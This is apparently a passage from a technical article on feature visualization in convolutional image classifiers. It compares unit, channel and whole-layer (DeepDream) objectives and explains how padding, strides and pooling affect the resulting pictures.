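| 4b | 14 × 14 | 235 | Billiard balls, trees with sky and ground |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 299 | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 363 | Dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 427 | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 587 | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
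| 5b | 7 × 7 | 715 | Mostly jumbled collages |

In layer 3a, each unit covers a small part of the image, and the appendix describes the pictures as a tiling of these small fields. The pictures become much more complex in 4a, just after a pooling step, and parts of objects appear for the first time. In 4b, some pictures include surroundings, such as the sky and ground around a tree.

For 4c, the appendix says that the unit objective can often help because the features have become so complex. The calculated widths fit this advice. From 4b on, the largest fields are wider than the image, which leaves no room for separate copies of a pattern that needs the whole field. But layer 4e still has detectors for textures such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower, and a texture can repeat at any depth, so depth alone does not determine whether the unit objective helps.

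The sequence is similar in other networks. *Feature Visualization I* also maximizes channel sums, and in both InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 its pictures progress from plain colors to patterns, then recognizable objects or parts of animals, and finally jumbled mixtures. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) used a network with ten convolutional layers that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. Its early channels gave colors and edges, then textures, then shapes. After the sixth layer, a few similar patterns dominated most pictures, and the researchers found them hard to interpret. They suggest that these layers represent the difference between the two cell types, which may not look like anything familiar.

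The training task therefore matters as well as depth. Deeper channels can show many recognizable things in a network that has learned a thousand kinds of objects, but may show very few in a network trained on two similar classes.

### When the channel picture has fewer objects

In deep layers, the expected contrast between the two objectives can reverse. In *Node Specificity in Convolutional Deep Nets Depends on Receptive Field Position*, Zipser (2015) trained a GoogLeNet on 869 categories of people and clothing, then maximized the same channels at single positions and at all positions together, starting from random dots.

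Maximizing an early-layer channel at a single position produced a small pattern, while maximizing it over all positions produced a large-scale structure that was consistent between runs. For a middle-layer channel, maximizing the central unit produced a large face looking forward. Maximizing the whole channel produced an older man in the center, small rows of people behind him on the left, and a partly hidden figure on the right. The rows of people did not appear in any of the single-position images.

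In a channel with still larger receptive fields, maximizing single positions produced crowded, confusing pictures full of facial features, while maximizing the whole channel produced more orderly scenes with only one or two clear faces. Zipser points out that most of the channel's units therefore did not have their preferred feature at the center of their receptive fields.

A likely reason is that these units all receive input from nearly the same pixels. If a unit responds to a face almost anywhere in its receptive field, one large face can activate many units at once, and a second face may lower the activation of more units than it raises. When only a single unit is maximized, the image doesn't have to activate the others, so features can accumulate wherever they raise that unit's activation a little. Zipser compared a handful of channels by eye in one network, so the study shows that the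 reversal can happen but not how common it is.

Repetition also occurs when the objective does not sum over a layer's positions. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes images optimized for a class score, such as "ostrich", that contain many repeated fragments. At each step, the gradient strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new pieces, such as extra heads. The paper's remedy, center-biased regularization, builds on the observation that heavy smoothing produces a single blurry object in the center. The remedy produces far fewer duplicates but does not guarantee a single object.

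Such repetition is less surprising for GoogLeNet, which averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes the class scores from these averages. Each class score is therefore a weighted sum of channel means, and copies can raise it in the same way.

### Why most published pictures use channels

*Feature Visualization* gives no reason for using the channel objective for most of its images, but two practical advantages follow from how the objective works. One image can represent a whole filter without anyone having to choose a position. In early layers, the pattern also fills the image, whereas maximizing a single unit changes only a small part of it.

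Reinbold and Westermann also argue that pictures for single units are hard to compare across layers or networks because each picture depends on the size of the unit's receptive field. Averaging over the whole map largely avoids this problem, which is useful in a catalog that covers every channel of a network.

Webb and colleagues call it "far more informative" to maximize combinations of units than a single unit, and they use channel sums for most of their pictures, but they do not show a side-by-side comparison. Kobayashi and Shouno made both kinds of picture for ResNet-34. They found the channel pictures good-looking but noted that the results varied with the experimental conditions.

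Filling the frame also makes the picture harder to interpret, because some parts may contribute little to the channel's total. Webb and colleagues address this with what they call activation filtering. They run the finished picture through the network, enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the picture, and use it to darken areas where the channel is inactive. They then run the darkened picture through the network. If its activation map is close to the original, the filtering has probably kept the parts that matter. The map is coarse in deep layers, so the bright areas show roughly where a feature is but not its outline.

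### When sum and mean differ

A channel's sum over an $H \times W$ grid is $HW$ times its mean, so the gradient of the sum is $HW$ times the gradient of the mean. On a 28 × 28 grid, with a fixed step size and no normalization, a step on the sum is 784 times as long as a step on the mean.

Many programs remove this difference by normalizing the gradient. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a notebook by Mordvintsev that the GitHub user izgzhen copied in 2018, describes the goal as maximizing the sum of a channel's activations, but the code computes the mean. The code then divides the gradient by its standard deviation, so using the sum would give practically the same steps. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) also uses the mean and divides the gradient by its length before taking steps of size 0.1. Adam rescales each step, which has nearly the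 same effect.

Normalization no longer makes them equivalent if the objective contains another term. With a penalty $R$ of weight $\lambda$,

$$\sum_{i,j}a_{i,j,c}-\lambda R = HW\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}a_{i,j,c}-\frac{\lambda}{HW}R\right)$$

The sum over a channel's $H \times W$ positions is $HW$ times the mean, so a penalty of weight $\lambda$ used with the sum is equivalent to one of weight $\lambda/HW$ used with the mean. Kobayashi and Shouno maximize the mean and use weight decay, a penalty on the image's magnitude, with a weight of $10^{-6}$. At the two deeper layers they show, ResNet-34 has 56 × 56 positions for an image 224 pixels wide. If they had maximized the sum with the same weight, the penalty at those layers would have been 3,136 times weaker relative to the activations.

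The same factor can distort a comparison between a unit and a channel. When the channel objective is a mean, each position contributes only $1/HW$ of its activation, so a penalty that suits the unit objective may be too strong for the channel objective. The channel picture may then look faint or smooth because of the penalty rather than the feature.

### Other ways to pool an activation map

The sum is only one way to turn an activation map into a single number, and the choice affects whether copies are worth drawing.

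Suppose again that $n$ separate copies share a fixed norm, so that each has $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the activation of a single copy. If the objective adds up the $q$-th powers of the activations, the copies multiply the score by

$$n\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{q}=n^{1-q/2}$$

For the plain sum, $q=1$ and the factor is $\sqrt{n}$. For the sum of squares, $q=2$ and the factor is 1, so separate copies don't change the score. For higher powers, copies lower the score, and as $q$ grows, the score comes to depend only on the largest activation. The next table gives the scores of the four signals from the earlier example under different pooling methods, all applied after the ReLU. In the last column, the program replaces each activation with the largest of itself and its two neighbors, then adds the results.

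| Signal | Maximum | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum after max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2.45 | 3.27 | 6.33 | 8.98 |
| Two copies | 1.73 | 4.62 | 6.67 | 11.55 |
| Three copies | 1.57 | 4.47 | 6.70 | 11.85 |
| Four copies | 1.41 | 5.66 | 8.00 | 11.31 |

**The spatial maximum** has a nonzero gradient only for the most active unit, so it works like a unit objective whose position depends on the starting image. The position can change during the ascent if another unit becomes the most active. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), which summarizes activation maps to find the concepts a network has learned, similarly describes the maximum as capturing the place that activates a channel most, and the mean as capturing the amount of the feature in the image.

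**The squared norm** of one activation map gives each unit a gradient proportional to its current activation, so activation grows faster where it is already high. DeepDream applies the same squaring to a whole layer. In the example, the alternating signal still scores highest, but only 26 percent above one copy, compared with 73 percent for the plain sum. If the program limits pixel values instead of the picture's norm, adding separate copies raises the sum of squares, and the picture can fill with them. Squaring pre-ReLU values would also reward strongly negative activations, so the picture could show the opposite of what activates the channel.

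Reinbold and Westermann propose **max pooling before averaging**, using overlapping 3 × 3 neighborhoods. The pooling adds a nonlinearity, so the last filter's arrangement matters even without a ReLU. In the example, pooling also favors more widely spaced copies, because one strong unit can also be the maximum in the neighborhoods around nearby units. The alternating signal scores lower than two or three copies.

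Reinbold and Westermann tested pooling methods by trying to identify, from a finished picture, the combination of channels that had produced it. For 80 channels in one layer of a DenseNet, an image classifier, they recovered the combinations almost perfectly when the pictures were made with max pooling followed by a mean, but failed when they were made with a plain mean or a single unit. When they added a term that rewards images for activating the chosen channels and few others, recovery was accurate with all three. The advantage of max pooling therefore depends on the rest of the objective. The test also measures only how well a computer can recover the target, not how well a person can interpret the picture.

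*Feature Visualization I* compares three other objectives and finds similar patterns for the first four channels of an InceptionV3 layer. Each objective minimizes a distance between the activation map and a map filled with the value 200. The first distance adds up all the gaps, so minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the activations. The second squares the gaps before adding them and takes the square root, which gives weaker units more weight. But because the target is so high, a unit at 10 still gets 95 percent of the weight of a unit at 0, so the result should be close to that of the sum.

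The article presents the third distance as the largest single gap. But on a two-dimensional map, the PyTorch function in its code returns the largest row total, so each step raises the weakest row. None of the three objectives targets the most active unit, so their agreement does not show that maximizing the channel's highest activation over all positions would give the same picture.

**A local window** limits the sum to a block of neighboring positions. Lucent's `localgroup_weight` function lets the user set the window's position and size and a weight for each channel. With a weight of 1 for one channel and 0 for the rest, a window of one position gives the unit objective, and a window over the whole map gives the channel objective. In a layer with receptive fields of width $r$ and combined stride $S$, a window $m$ positions wide spans $r+(m-1)S$ pixels. In AlexNet's first pooling layer,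 this is 19 pixels for one position, 35 for three and 227 for all 27. A researcher can use an intermediate window to see how a few neighboring copies of the pattern share space.

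## Maximizing a whole layer, as in DeepDream

The layer objective sums the squares of a layer's activations over every channel and position. It doesn't select a channel, so it doesn't specify a particular pattern. *Feature Visualization* recommends this objective for studying a layer as a whole. The result depends heavily on the starting image, usually a photograph, because squaring gives the most weight to whatever the layer already responds to in that image.

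### Each activation as its own weight

Half the sum of squares has the same best image as the full sum and a simpler gradient:

$$E(x)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,c}a_{i,j,c}(x)^2$$

The derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$ with respect to $a$ is $a$ itself, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{i,j,c}a_{i,j,c}\,\frac{\partial a_{i,j,c}}{\partial x_p}$$

For a whole-layer objective, the program backpropagates each unit's activation, instead of the gradient of 1 it uses for a unit or channel objective. If two units depend equally strongly on a pixel, a unit with activation 6 therefore has three times as much influence on that pixel as a unit with activation 2, and a unit with activation 0 has none.

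Google Research released the original DeepDream code in July 2015 as the notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which defines the whole-layer objective in one line. The file, `dream.ipynb`, is in a repository that Google Research archived in December 2023. Caffe, a software library for neural networks, stores two arrays for each layer's output: `data` for the activations and `diff` for the gradient. The line `dst.diff[:] = dst.data` copies the activations into the gradient array, without ever computing the value being maximized. Caffe's backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

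The notebook describes the goal as maximizing the L2 norm of the activations, the square root of the sum of their squares. The gradient of the norm is the gradient of $E$ divided by the norm, so rescaling the gradient before every step removes the difference between maximizing the norm and maximizing $E$. It also removes the difference between a sum and a mean. Mordvintsev's later TensorFlow version, in the copy by izgzhen, maximizes the mean of the squares.

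### The 2015 program and its settings

By default, the notebook uses GoogLeNet and the layer `inception_4c/output`. In the network definition hosted by MIT CSAIL, this layer joins four groups of 128, 256, 64 and 64 channels, or 512 in total. The example photograph of a cloudy sky is 1,024 × 575 pixels. At that size the layer's grid has 64 × 36 positions, so the objective involves about 1.2 million activations.

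Each step of the ascent has five parts:

1. The program shifts the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels along each axis. Pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
2. It runs the image forward to the chosen layer and copies the activations into the gradient array.
3. It works backward to get a gradient over the pixels.
4. It divides this gradient by its mean absolute value, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds it to the image.
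5. It reverses the shift and limits all color values to the range from 0 to 255.

Each step changes color values by 1.5 on average, whichever layer the user picks, because of the division in part 4. Ten steps can therefore change them by at most 15 on average.

The program runs this ascent at four image sizes, called octaves. It first makes three smaller copies of the photograph, dividing the width and height by 1.4 each time, which gives widths of about 373, 522, 731 and 1,024 pixels. It takes ten steps on the smallest copy, then subtracts the unprocessed copy from the result to isolate the detail that the ascent added. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next copy and takes ten more steps. It repeats this at each size up to the full-size photograph, for 40 steps in total. The photograph's own fine detail survives because the program adds the new detail to a fresh copy at each size.

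A pattern drawn in the smallest octave ends up about 2.7 times as wide as the same pattern drawn at full size. Without octaves, the objects in the picture would tend to be similar in size, because the layer responds to patterns within a limited range of pixel widths. Octaves let the program draw large shapes first and then add smaller ones on top.

*Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), a tutorial for the Keras library, uses another version that runs 20 steps at each of three image sizes, or octaves, and prints the score. The score rose from 0.45 to 5.69 at the smallest size, then dropped to 1.11 when the program enlarged the image and restored the lost detail. It rose to 8.30 at the second size, dropped to 1.27 after the next enlargement, and rose to 9.10 at the third. The score is an average, so the larger number of positions does not explain the drops. Enlarging widens every pattern and blurs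 its finest detail, and the layers respond much less to the result. Most of the final score in this run therefore came from changes made at the last size.

### Repeated steps as power iteration

The example with eight values shows what happens when a program repeats such steps. The filter is again −1, 2, −1 and the ends of the signal join up, but this time there is no ReLU. For a signal of norm 1, the score (the sum of squared outputs) is 11.7 for one copy of the filter and 16 for the alternating signal. 16 is the maximum, since the filter multiplies the norm by at most 4. Negative outputs provide 46 percent of the score for the single copy and half for the alternating signal.

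The filter is symmetric, so the backward pass applies the same filter again. One step of ascent on half the sum of squares filters the signal twice, multiplies the result by the step size $\epsilon$ and adds it to the signal. Any signal of eight values is a sum of waves, and the filter changes the size of each wave but not its shape. If the filter multiplies a wave by $g$, one step multiplies it by $1+\epsilon g^2$. The table gives the growth at a step size of 0.1.

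| Waves across the signal | Filter multiplies the wave by | Growth in one step | Growth in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| 2 (1 0 −1 0, repeated) | 2 | 1.40 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 2.17 | 47.6 |
| 4 (1 −1, repeated) | 4 | 2.60 | 118.8 |

The filter responds only twice as strongly to the alternating pattern as to the pattern that repeats every four values, but after five steps the alternating pattern has grown about 22 times as much. This is power iteration, in which repeated multiplication by the same matrix makes the direction that the matrix enlarges most dominate all others. If the ascent starts from one copy of the filter, the alternating pattern's share of the signal's squared norm rises from 33 percent to 81 percent after five steps and 96 percent after ten.

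In this example, nearly every starting signal leads to the same pattern. The starting signal only determines whether the high values end up at odd or even positions. The exceptions are signals with no alternating part, such as 1 0 −1 0 repeated, which grow without changing shape.

DeepDream's growth is slower than in the table because the program rescales the gradient to give every step the same average size. In the first octave of fchollet's run, which also rescales the gradient, the score rose by 0.18 to 0.34 at every step instead of growing exponentially. But rescaling divides the whole gradient by the same number, so patterns that produce strong responses still gain more than others within each step.

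### Why different features win in different places

In a real network, different starting images can lead to different patterns. With ReLUs and no biases, the network's activations are a linear function of the image only while the same units stay active. Each step still multiplies the image by a matrix, but the matrix changes when a unit switches on or off. Different units are active in different parts of a photograph, so different patterns grow fastest in each part.

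Features also compete for the same pixels. The blog author blbadger, in *Feature Visualization II*, gives an example of two features with exactly opposite gradients on a patch of 2 by 2 pixels:

$$g_0=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad g_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

If the program maximizes the plain sum of the two activations, the gradients cancel and the patch does not change. The squared objective favors the stronger feature. If the activations are 3 and 1, the total gradient is $3g_0+g_1=2g_0$. A step of size 0.1 raises the first activation to 3.8 and lowers the second to 0.2. The next step raises the first to 5.24 and pushes the second below zero, where its ReLU sets it to zero. In another part of the image, where the activations start at 1 and 3, the second feature suppresses the first.

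Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this feedback with the example of a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. Each pass makes the cloud look more like a bird, which makes the network detect a bird more strongly on the next pass.

Features can also reinforce each other. If ten channels each have an activation of 1 and the same gradient over the pixels, their combined effect on the image has a weight of 10. This outweighs the effect of a single channel with an activation of 5 and an opposing gradient of the same size. Optimization can therefore favor a pattern that many channels respond to over one that a single channel detects strongly.

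Because this competition is local, neighboring parts of one shape can develop into different things. This may explain the hybrid animals in the Inceptionism post, such as the "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". As with a channel objective, every copy of a pattern adds to the score, so patterns can spread over the whole image.

### How much the starting photograph matters

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the objects that appeared in a photograph were regularly linked to its original content. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. This is consistent with gradient ascent, since a horizon or a leaf may weakly activate channels for objects with similar outlines, and the ascent then strengthens the channels that were more active at the start.

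A related method makes the photograph's role explicit. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, call it caricaturization. It also starts from a photograph $x_0$, but it takes the weights from that photograph and keeps them fixed. Apart from a constant factor and penalties that keep the image smooth and its colors in range, the program maximizes

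$$\sum_{i,j,c}\max\bigl(0,a_{i,j,c}(x_0)\bigr)\,a_{i,j,c}(x)$$

For a layer after its ReLU, the gradient of this sum at the photograph is the same as DeepDream's, but the two methods diverge from the second step on. In a caricature, a unit that was inactive in the photograph always has a weight of zero. In DeepDream, the same unit can become active as a side effect of other changes, and the program then amplifies it too.

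In the eight-value example, the alternating pattern's share of the squared norm levels off at 55 percent when the weights are fixed at the signed outputs for one copy of the filter. It approaches 100 percent when the weights follow the current signal. DeepDream can therefore move much further from its starting image than a caricature does.

blbadger tested the influence of the start with GoogLeNet, using a plain sum over the layer instead of squares. The starting images were pictures that gradient ascent had already produced for particular classes. Maximizing layer 4a added animal eyes and fur whatever the start, and layer 4b tended to add animal faces. Layer 4c depended more on the start. An image for "stoplight" gained bridges, doors and trees, while an image for "volcano" gained clouds and animal faces. These are a few examples judged by eye, and the starting images already contained patterns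 that activate a network strongly, so photographs may behave differently.

Starting from a photograph may also help keep noise out of the picture, because a photograph already has the smoothness of natural images. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because maximizing a class score from a photograph without any smoothing added only noise in blbadger's experiment. blbadger suggests that the final output changes discontinuously with the image while the outputs of inner layers do not, but class scores in a ReLU network are continuous, so at most they change more abruptly. Another possible reason is that a layer objective combines gradients from many units, and fine patterns that raise one activation may lower another.

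The notebook feeds the program's output back in 100 times, enlarging the center of the picture by about 5 percent each time. It notes that the original photograph soon becomes irrelevant and that random noise also works as a starting image. The photograph loses its influence partly because of the zoom, since the hundredth frame covers an area only about six pixels wide in the original. The notebook also reports that some patterns appear more often than others and compares them to basins of attraction, which are sets of starting points that lead to the same end state. Power iteration would produce the same tendency.

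In the notebook, the user can choose features without naming a channel by supplying a second image, called a guide, such as a picture of flowers. At each position in the layer, the program compares the list of channel activations with the lists from every position in the guide and picks the one with the largest dot product. It then backpropagates that list instead of the current activations. The ascent strengthens features of the guide wherever the photograph already resembles them. If the best match at every position were the photograph's own list, the procedure would be ordinary DeepDream.

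### From strokes to animals

The choice of layer limits what can appear. The notebook's second example uses `inception_3b/5x5_reduce`, an earlier layer of GoogLeNet. Maximizing this layer strengthens edges and textures and makes the photograph look like an impressionist painting. Its units depend on a region at most 59 pixels wide, compared with 299 pixels for units in 4c, so they can respond to a brushstroke or a small ornament but not to the arrangement of a whole animal.

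Mahendran and Vedaldi used successive layers of VGG-M, an image classifier similar to AlexNet, to make caricatures of one photograph of a red fox. The first block of layers only made the colors more saturated. The second convolutional layer strengthened long, straight structures, the fourth strengthened round ones, and the fifth strengthened the fox's head. The fully connected layers after that produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background. These layers have no grid of positions, so their activations tie a feature less closely to its original place.

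Animals appear so often because of the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that their network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, and the notebook that izgzhen copied attributes the dogs to ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs used to train GoogLeNet. About 400 of the 1,000 classes in the usual ImageNet training set are animals, including about 120 dog breeds. A network trained to distinguish so many breeds needs many channels for fur, snouts and eyes, and one dog's face can activate many of them at once.

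Results from a network trained on different data support this explanation. Mordvintsev and colleagues also used a GoogLeNet that researchers at MIT had trained on photographs of places. When they started from random noise, the resulting pictures were full of buildings and landscapes. The network's design and the method were the same, so the difference most likely came from the data.

### Squared norm or plain mean

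People use the name DeepDream for different objectives. Nguyen and colleagues treat DeepDream as activation maximization for a group of neurons, while Mahendran and Vedaldi note that some people use "deep dream" for maximizing a single component. Mordvintsev's TensorFlow notebook runs its DeepDream function on one channel, starting from a photograph.

A later tutorial by fchollet still squares the activations and combines four layers of InceptionV3, `mixed4` to `mixed7`, with weights that rise from 1 to 2.5. The DeepDream tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, adds the mean activation of `mixed3` to that of `mixed5`, without squaring. It runs 100 steps at each of five image sizes.

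A plain mean gives every unit the same weight. The next table compares the weights that the program backpropagates, omitting the constant factor $1/N$ for a layer of $N$ units.

| Activation | Weight with half the squared norm | Weight with the plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, after a ReLU that blocked a negative value | 0 | 1, but the ReLU blocks it |
| −2, before the ReLU | −2 | 1 |

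Maximizing the plain mean after a ReLU still favors features the layer has already detected, because inactive units pass no gradient back to the image. The result therefore also depends on the starting photograph. But weak and strong responses have equal weight, so the mean does less to favor the stronger feature when two conflict.

If the activations are taken before the ReLU, maximizing their squared norm pushes negative values such as −2 further down, while maximizing their mean pushes them up.

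As described earlier, the mean of one channel before its ReLU doesn't depend on how the last filter arranges its weights. The mean of a whole layer before its ReLUs loses even more information, because it also adds up the weights of all the filters for each input channel. A layer with hundreds of filters then gives the same objective as one filter with a single weight per input channel. The TensorFlow tutorial avoids this problem because it uses the mixed layers of InceptionV3, which join their channels after the ReLUs.

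In the 2015 notebook, whether the program squares negative activations depends on the layer. In the default layer, `inception_4c/output`, all four groups of channels have passed through a ReLU, so no activation is negative. The early-layer example uses a `5x5_reduce` convolution. MIT CSAIL's network definition lists the ReLU after that convolution as a separate layer, and the Caffe code distributed by Debian stops a forward pass right after the layer the user names, so the program squares values from before the ReLU, including negative ones. This may be hard to notice in the picture, since the opposite of an edge is the same edge with light and dark reversed.

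The squared norm is also more sensitive than the plain mean to differences in scale between channels. If all the activations of one channel were ten times as large, their gradients would be too, so the channel's contribution to the pixel gradient would grow 10-fold with the plain mean and 100-fold with the squared norm. A few channels with large values can therefore dominate an image made with the squared norm, even if their features are no more important to the network. The same applies to whole layers when a program combines several. Taking a mean for each layer corrects for the number of units but not for the size of their values.

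Even with a plain sum, the ascent does not raise every channel. blbadger maximized all 768 channels of one InceptionV3 layer together, and the average activation of many channels did not change after three octaves. According to blbadger, no single image can maximize all the features, so the program finds a kind of average of them. A layer picture is therefore weak evidence about any particular channel in the layer.

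## How borders, strides, image size and jitter change the result

Padding makes units near the border of a convolutional layer behave differently from units in the middle, and strides and pooling make activations depend on shifts of a few pixels. Maximizing different units in a channel can therefore produce different patterns, whereas in an exactly translation equivariant layer it would produce the same pattern in different places. Image size and random transformations also matter, because they affect a unit objective and a channel objective differently.

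### Padding marks the border

Most convolutional layers pad their input with zeros, which lets the filter reach the edge positions and keeps the output as large as the input. As a result, the response to a pattern can depend on its location. Suppose a filter copies the value of the pixel to its right. If the only bright pixel in a row is at the right end, it activates the unit one place to its left, and the channel sum is 1. If the bright pixel is at the left end, the sum is 0 because the unit that should respond would lie outside the grid.

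In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed that networks can learn to use this effect. Their network had a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by a ReLU and a maximum over all positions. They trained it to tell whether a patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image, and it was always right even though the patches were identical.

In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert trained four-layer networks to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. They placed the blocks near the top of the training images for one answer and near the bottom for the other, then tested the networks on images with the same placement and on images with top and bottom swapped.

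| Border handling | Accuracy, same placement | Accuracy, swapped placement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output as large as input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Opposite edges joined | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider margin of zeros, output larger than input | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the networks mostly relied on vertical position in the image instead of color order. With joined edges or the wider margin, every filter weight reaches every pixel, and swapping the placement made no difference.

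Training strongly favored learning location in these networks, because location revealed the answer. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested networks trained only to classify photographs. They froze the weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and trained one extra 3 by 3 layer to turn the activations into an image that brightens steadily from left to right. This target was the same for every photograph, so a photograph's content could not help the layer produce it.

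The correlation between the extra layer's output and the ramp was 0.01 when the layer received only raw pixels, 0.74 when it received activations from VGG-16, and 0.93 when it received activations from ResNet-152. Even with an all-black image, the correlation was 0.75 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. Deeper layers of VGG-16 held more information about position, with the correlation rising from 0.10 for the first block of layers to 0.66 for the fifth.

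Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Islam and his coauthors kept the weights the network had learned with padding, so part of the drop may come from the disruption itself. *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a larger study by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), concludes that a lack of padding prevents networks from encoding position.

This seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where networks without padding depended almost completely on location. The two studies probably measure different things. Without padding, all units in a layer apply the same function to real pixels, so no unit's activation contains information about the unit's position. But pixels near the edge belong to fewer receptive fields, so a maximum or sum over the whole grid can depend on location.

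The border's influence can reach far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded their test images with black borders of increasing width, and a ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart at 128 pixels from the edge. That is farther than any pixel in a 224-pixel-wide image can be from its nearest edge, which is at most 112 pixels away. In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran an all-zero image through a traffic-light detector and averaged the activation maps in each layer. In the second layer, the average map was constant except for an uneven border one unit wide. This border grew thicker in later layers and eventually spread inward as visible lines.

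### A unit in the center and a unit in the corner

In the last grid of VGG-16, the center unit is the only one of the 49 whose receptive field contains no padding. The top-left unit's field runs from pixel −90 to pixel 121 along each axis, so only 33 percent of its area lies inside the image. The middle of this field, which usually has the most influence, is about 16 pixels from the image's top and left edges. Maximizing this unit would therefore tend to give a pattern squeezed into the corner and cut off on two sides.

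In many deeper networks, such as ResNet-50, the receptive fields of units in the last layers are wider than the image, so they include padding at every position. A central position is still the best choice, because it keeps the padding in the outer part of the field, where pixels have the least influence.

Some channels respond to the border itself. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared the activations of each filter along the four edges with its activations in the rest of the grid, for filters of 3 by 3 or larger. They counted a filter if its edge activations stood out even from its most extreme activations elsewhere. They found 58 in GoogLeNet (1.7 percent), 81 in ResNet-50 (2.0 percent) and 138 in MobileNetV3 (2.7 percent). A slightly looser threshold gave 193 for ResNet-50. Some of the filters also responded distinctively in corners.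 In the examples shown, the effect disappeared when the padding used mirrored values instead of zeros.

Padding has a modest direct effect on most channels. But in a channel of this kind, a corner unit's activation depends partly on the zeros around the image, which the program can't change. A picture made for that unit would show what activates it most next to a border, and could be misleading about the rest of the channel.

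Padding can also suppress a response. Alsallakh and colleagues found a horizontal band near the top of the image where their detector missed clearly visible traffic lights. One light in this band scored only 7 percent, but the same light scored high when the scene was shifted up or down. With mirrored padding, the detector could find traffic lights in the band.

Opposite corners may differ as well. When a ResNet processes an image 224 pixels wide, the layers that halve the grid use the zero padding only on the top and left sides. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filters near these layers were lopsided. Retraining with images 225 pixels wide, which uses the padding evenly, made the filters much more symmetrical and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65 to 76.01 percent. Changing the image size only during visualization would not correct filters that the network has already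 learned.

Before choosing a position, a researcher can run a uniform image through the network and look at the channel's activation map. Units with different activations in this map are not interchangeable.

A channel objective includes the border units, but each is only one of many. The main border effect is that pixels near the edges contribute to fewer units. With a 3 by 3 filter and one row of zero padding, a pixel in the middle of the image contributes to nine units and a corner pixel to only four. Alsallakh and colleagues extended this count through whole networks by setting every weight to 1 and computing the gradient of the sum of the last convolutional layer. Pixels near the edges had fewer paths to the output, and the affected margin took up a larger share of smaller images. A channel picture may therefore be weaker near its edges for reasons unrelated to the feature.

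According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), location can still be recovered after each channel has been averaged over all positions, because different channels respond to different places.

### Strides and pooling

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example of how pooling breaks equivariance. A pooling layer that keeps the larger value of each pair turns the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. Shifting the signal by one place changes which values are paired, and the output becomes 1 1 1 1. The channel sum doubles from 2 to 4, although the signal contains the same pattern.

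Zhang measured the loss of shift equivariance in a VGG network on images 32 pixels wide, with opposite edges joined to remove border effects. All layers before the first subsampling were exactly equivariant. After it, exact equivariance held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each later pooling layer doubled that multiple.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that shifting the image doesn't change a channel's sum if there is no subsampling, or if the activation map is smooth enough for the values kept by subsampling to determine the missing ones. Without subsampling, a shift only rearranges the terms of the sum.

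If a detector tolerates small displacements, the sum of its units can stay constant as a part moves, even though the individual units change. The sum changes if the detector is active only when the part is exactly at the center of its receptive field. With a stride of two, such a detector would respond to the part at even pixels and miss it at odd ones.

Real networks satisfy the condition only partly. Azulay and Weiss shrank photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel. In the PyTorch version of ResNet-50, this changed the predicted class 20 percent of the time. When they instead moved a crop of the original photograph by one pixel, the class changed 6 percent of the time. Readouts trained on early layers changed their prediction less than 5 percent of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

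Blurring the values before subsampling reduces the effect of shifts. In Zhang's small example, a blur turns the two outputs into 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which both add up to 3. In ResNet-50, blurring raised the share of shifted image pairs that got the same class by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the filter. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a form of subsampling that adapts to the input and gives exact invariance when opposite edges of the image are joined. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) is a more recent paper on the problem.

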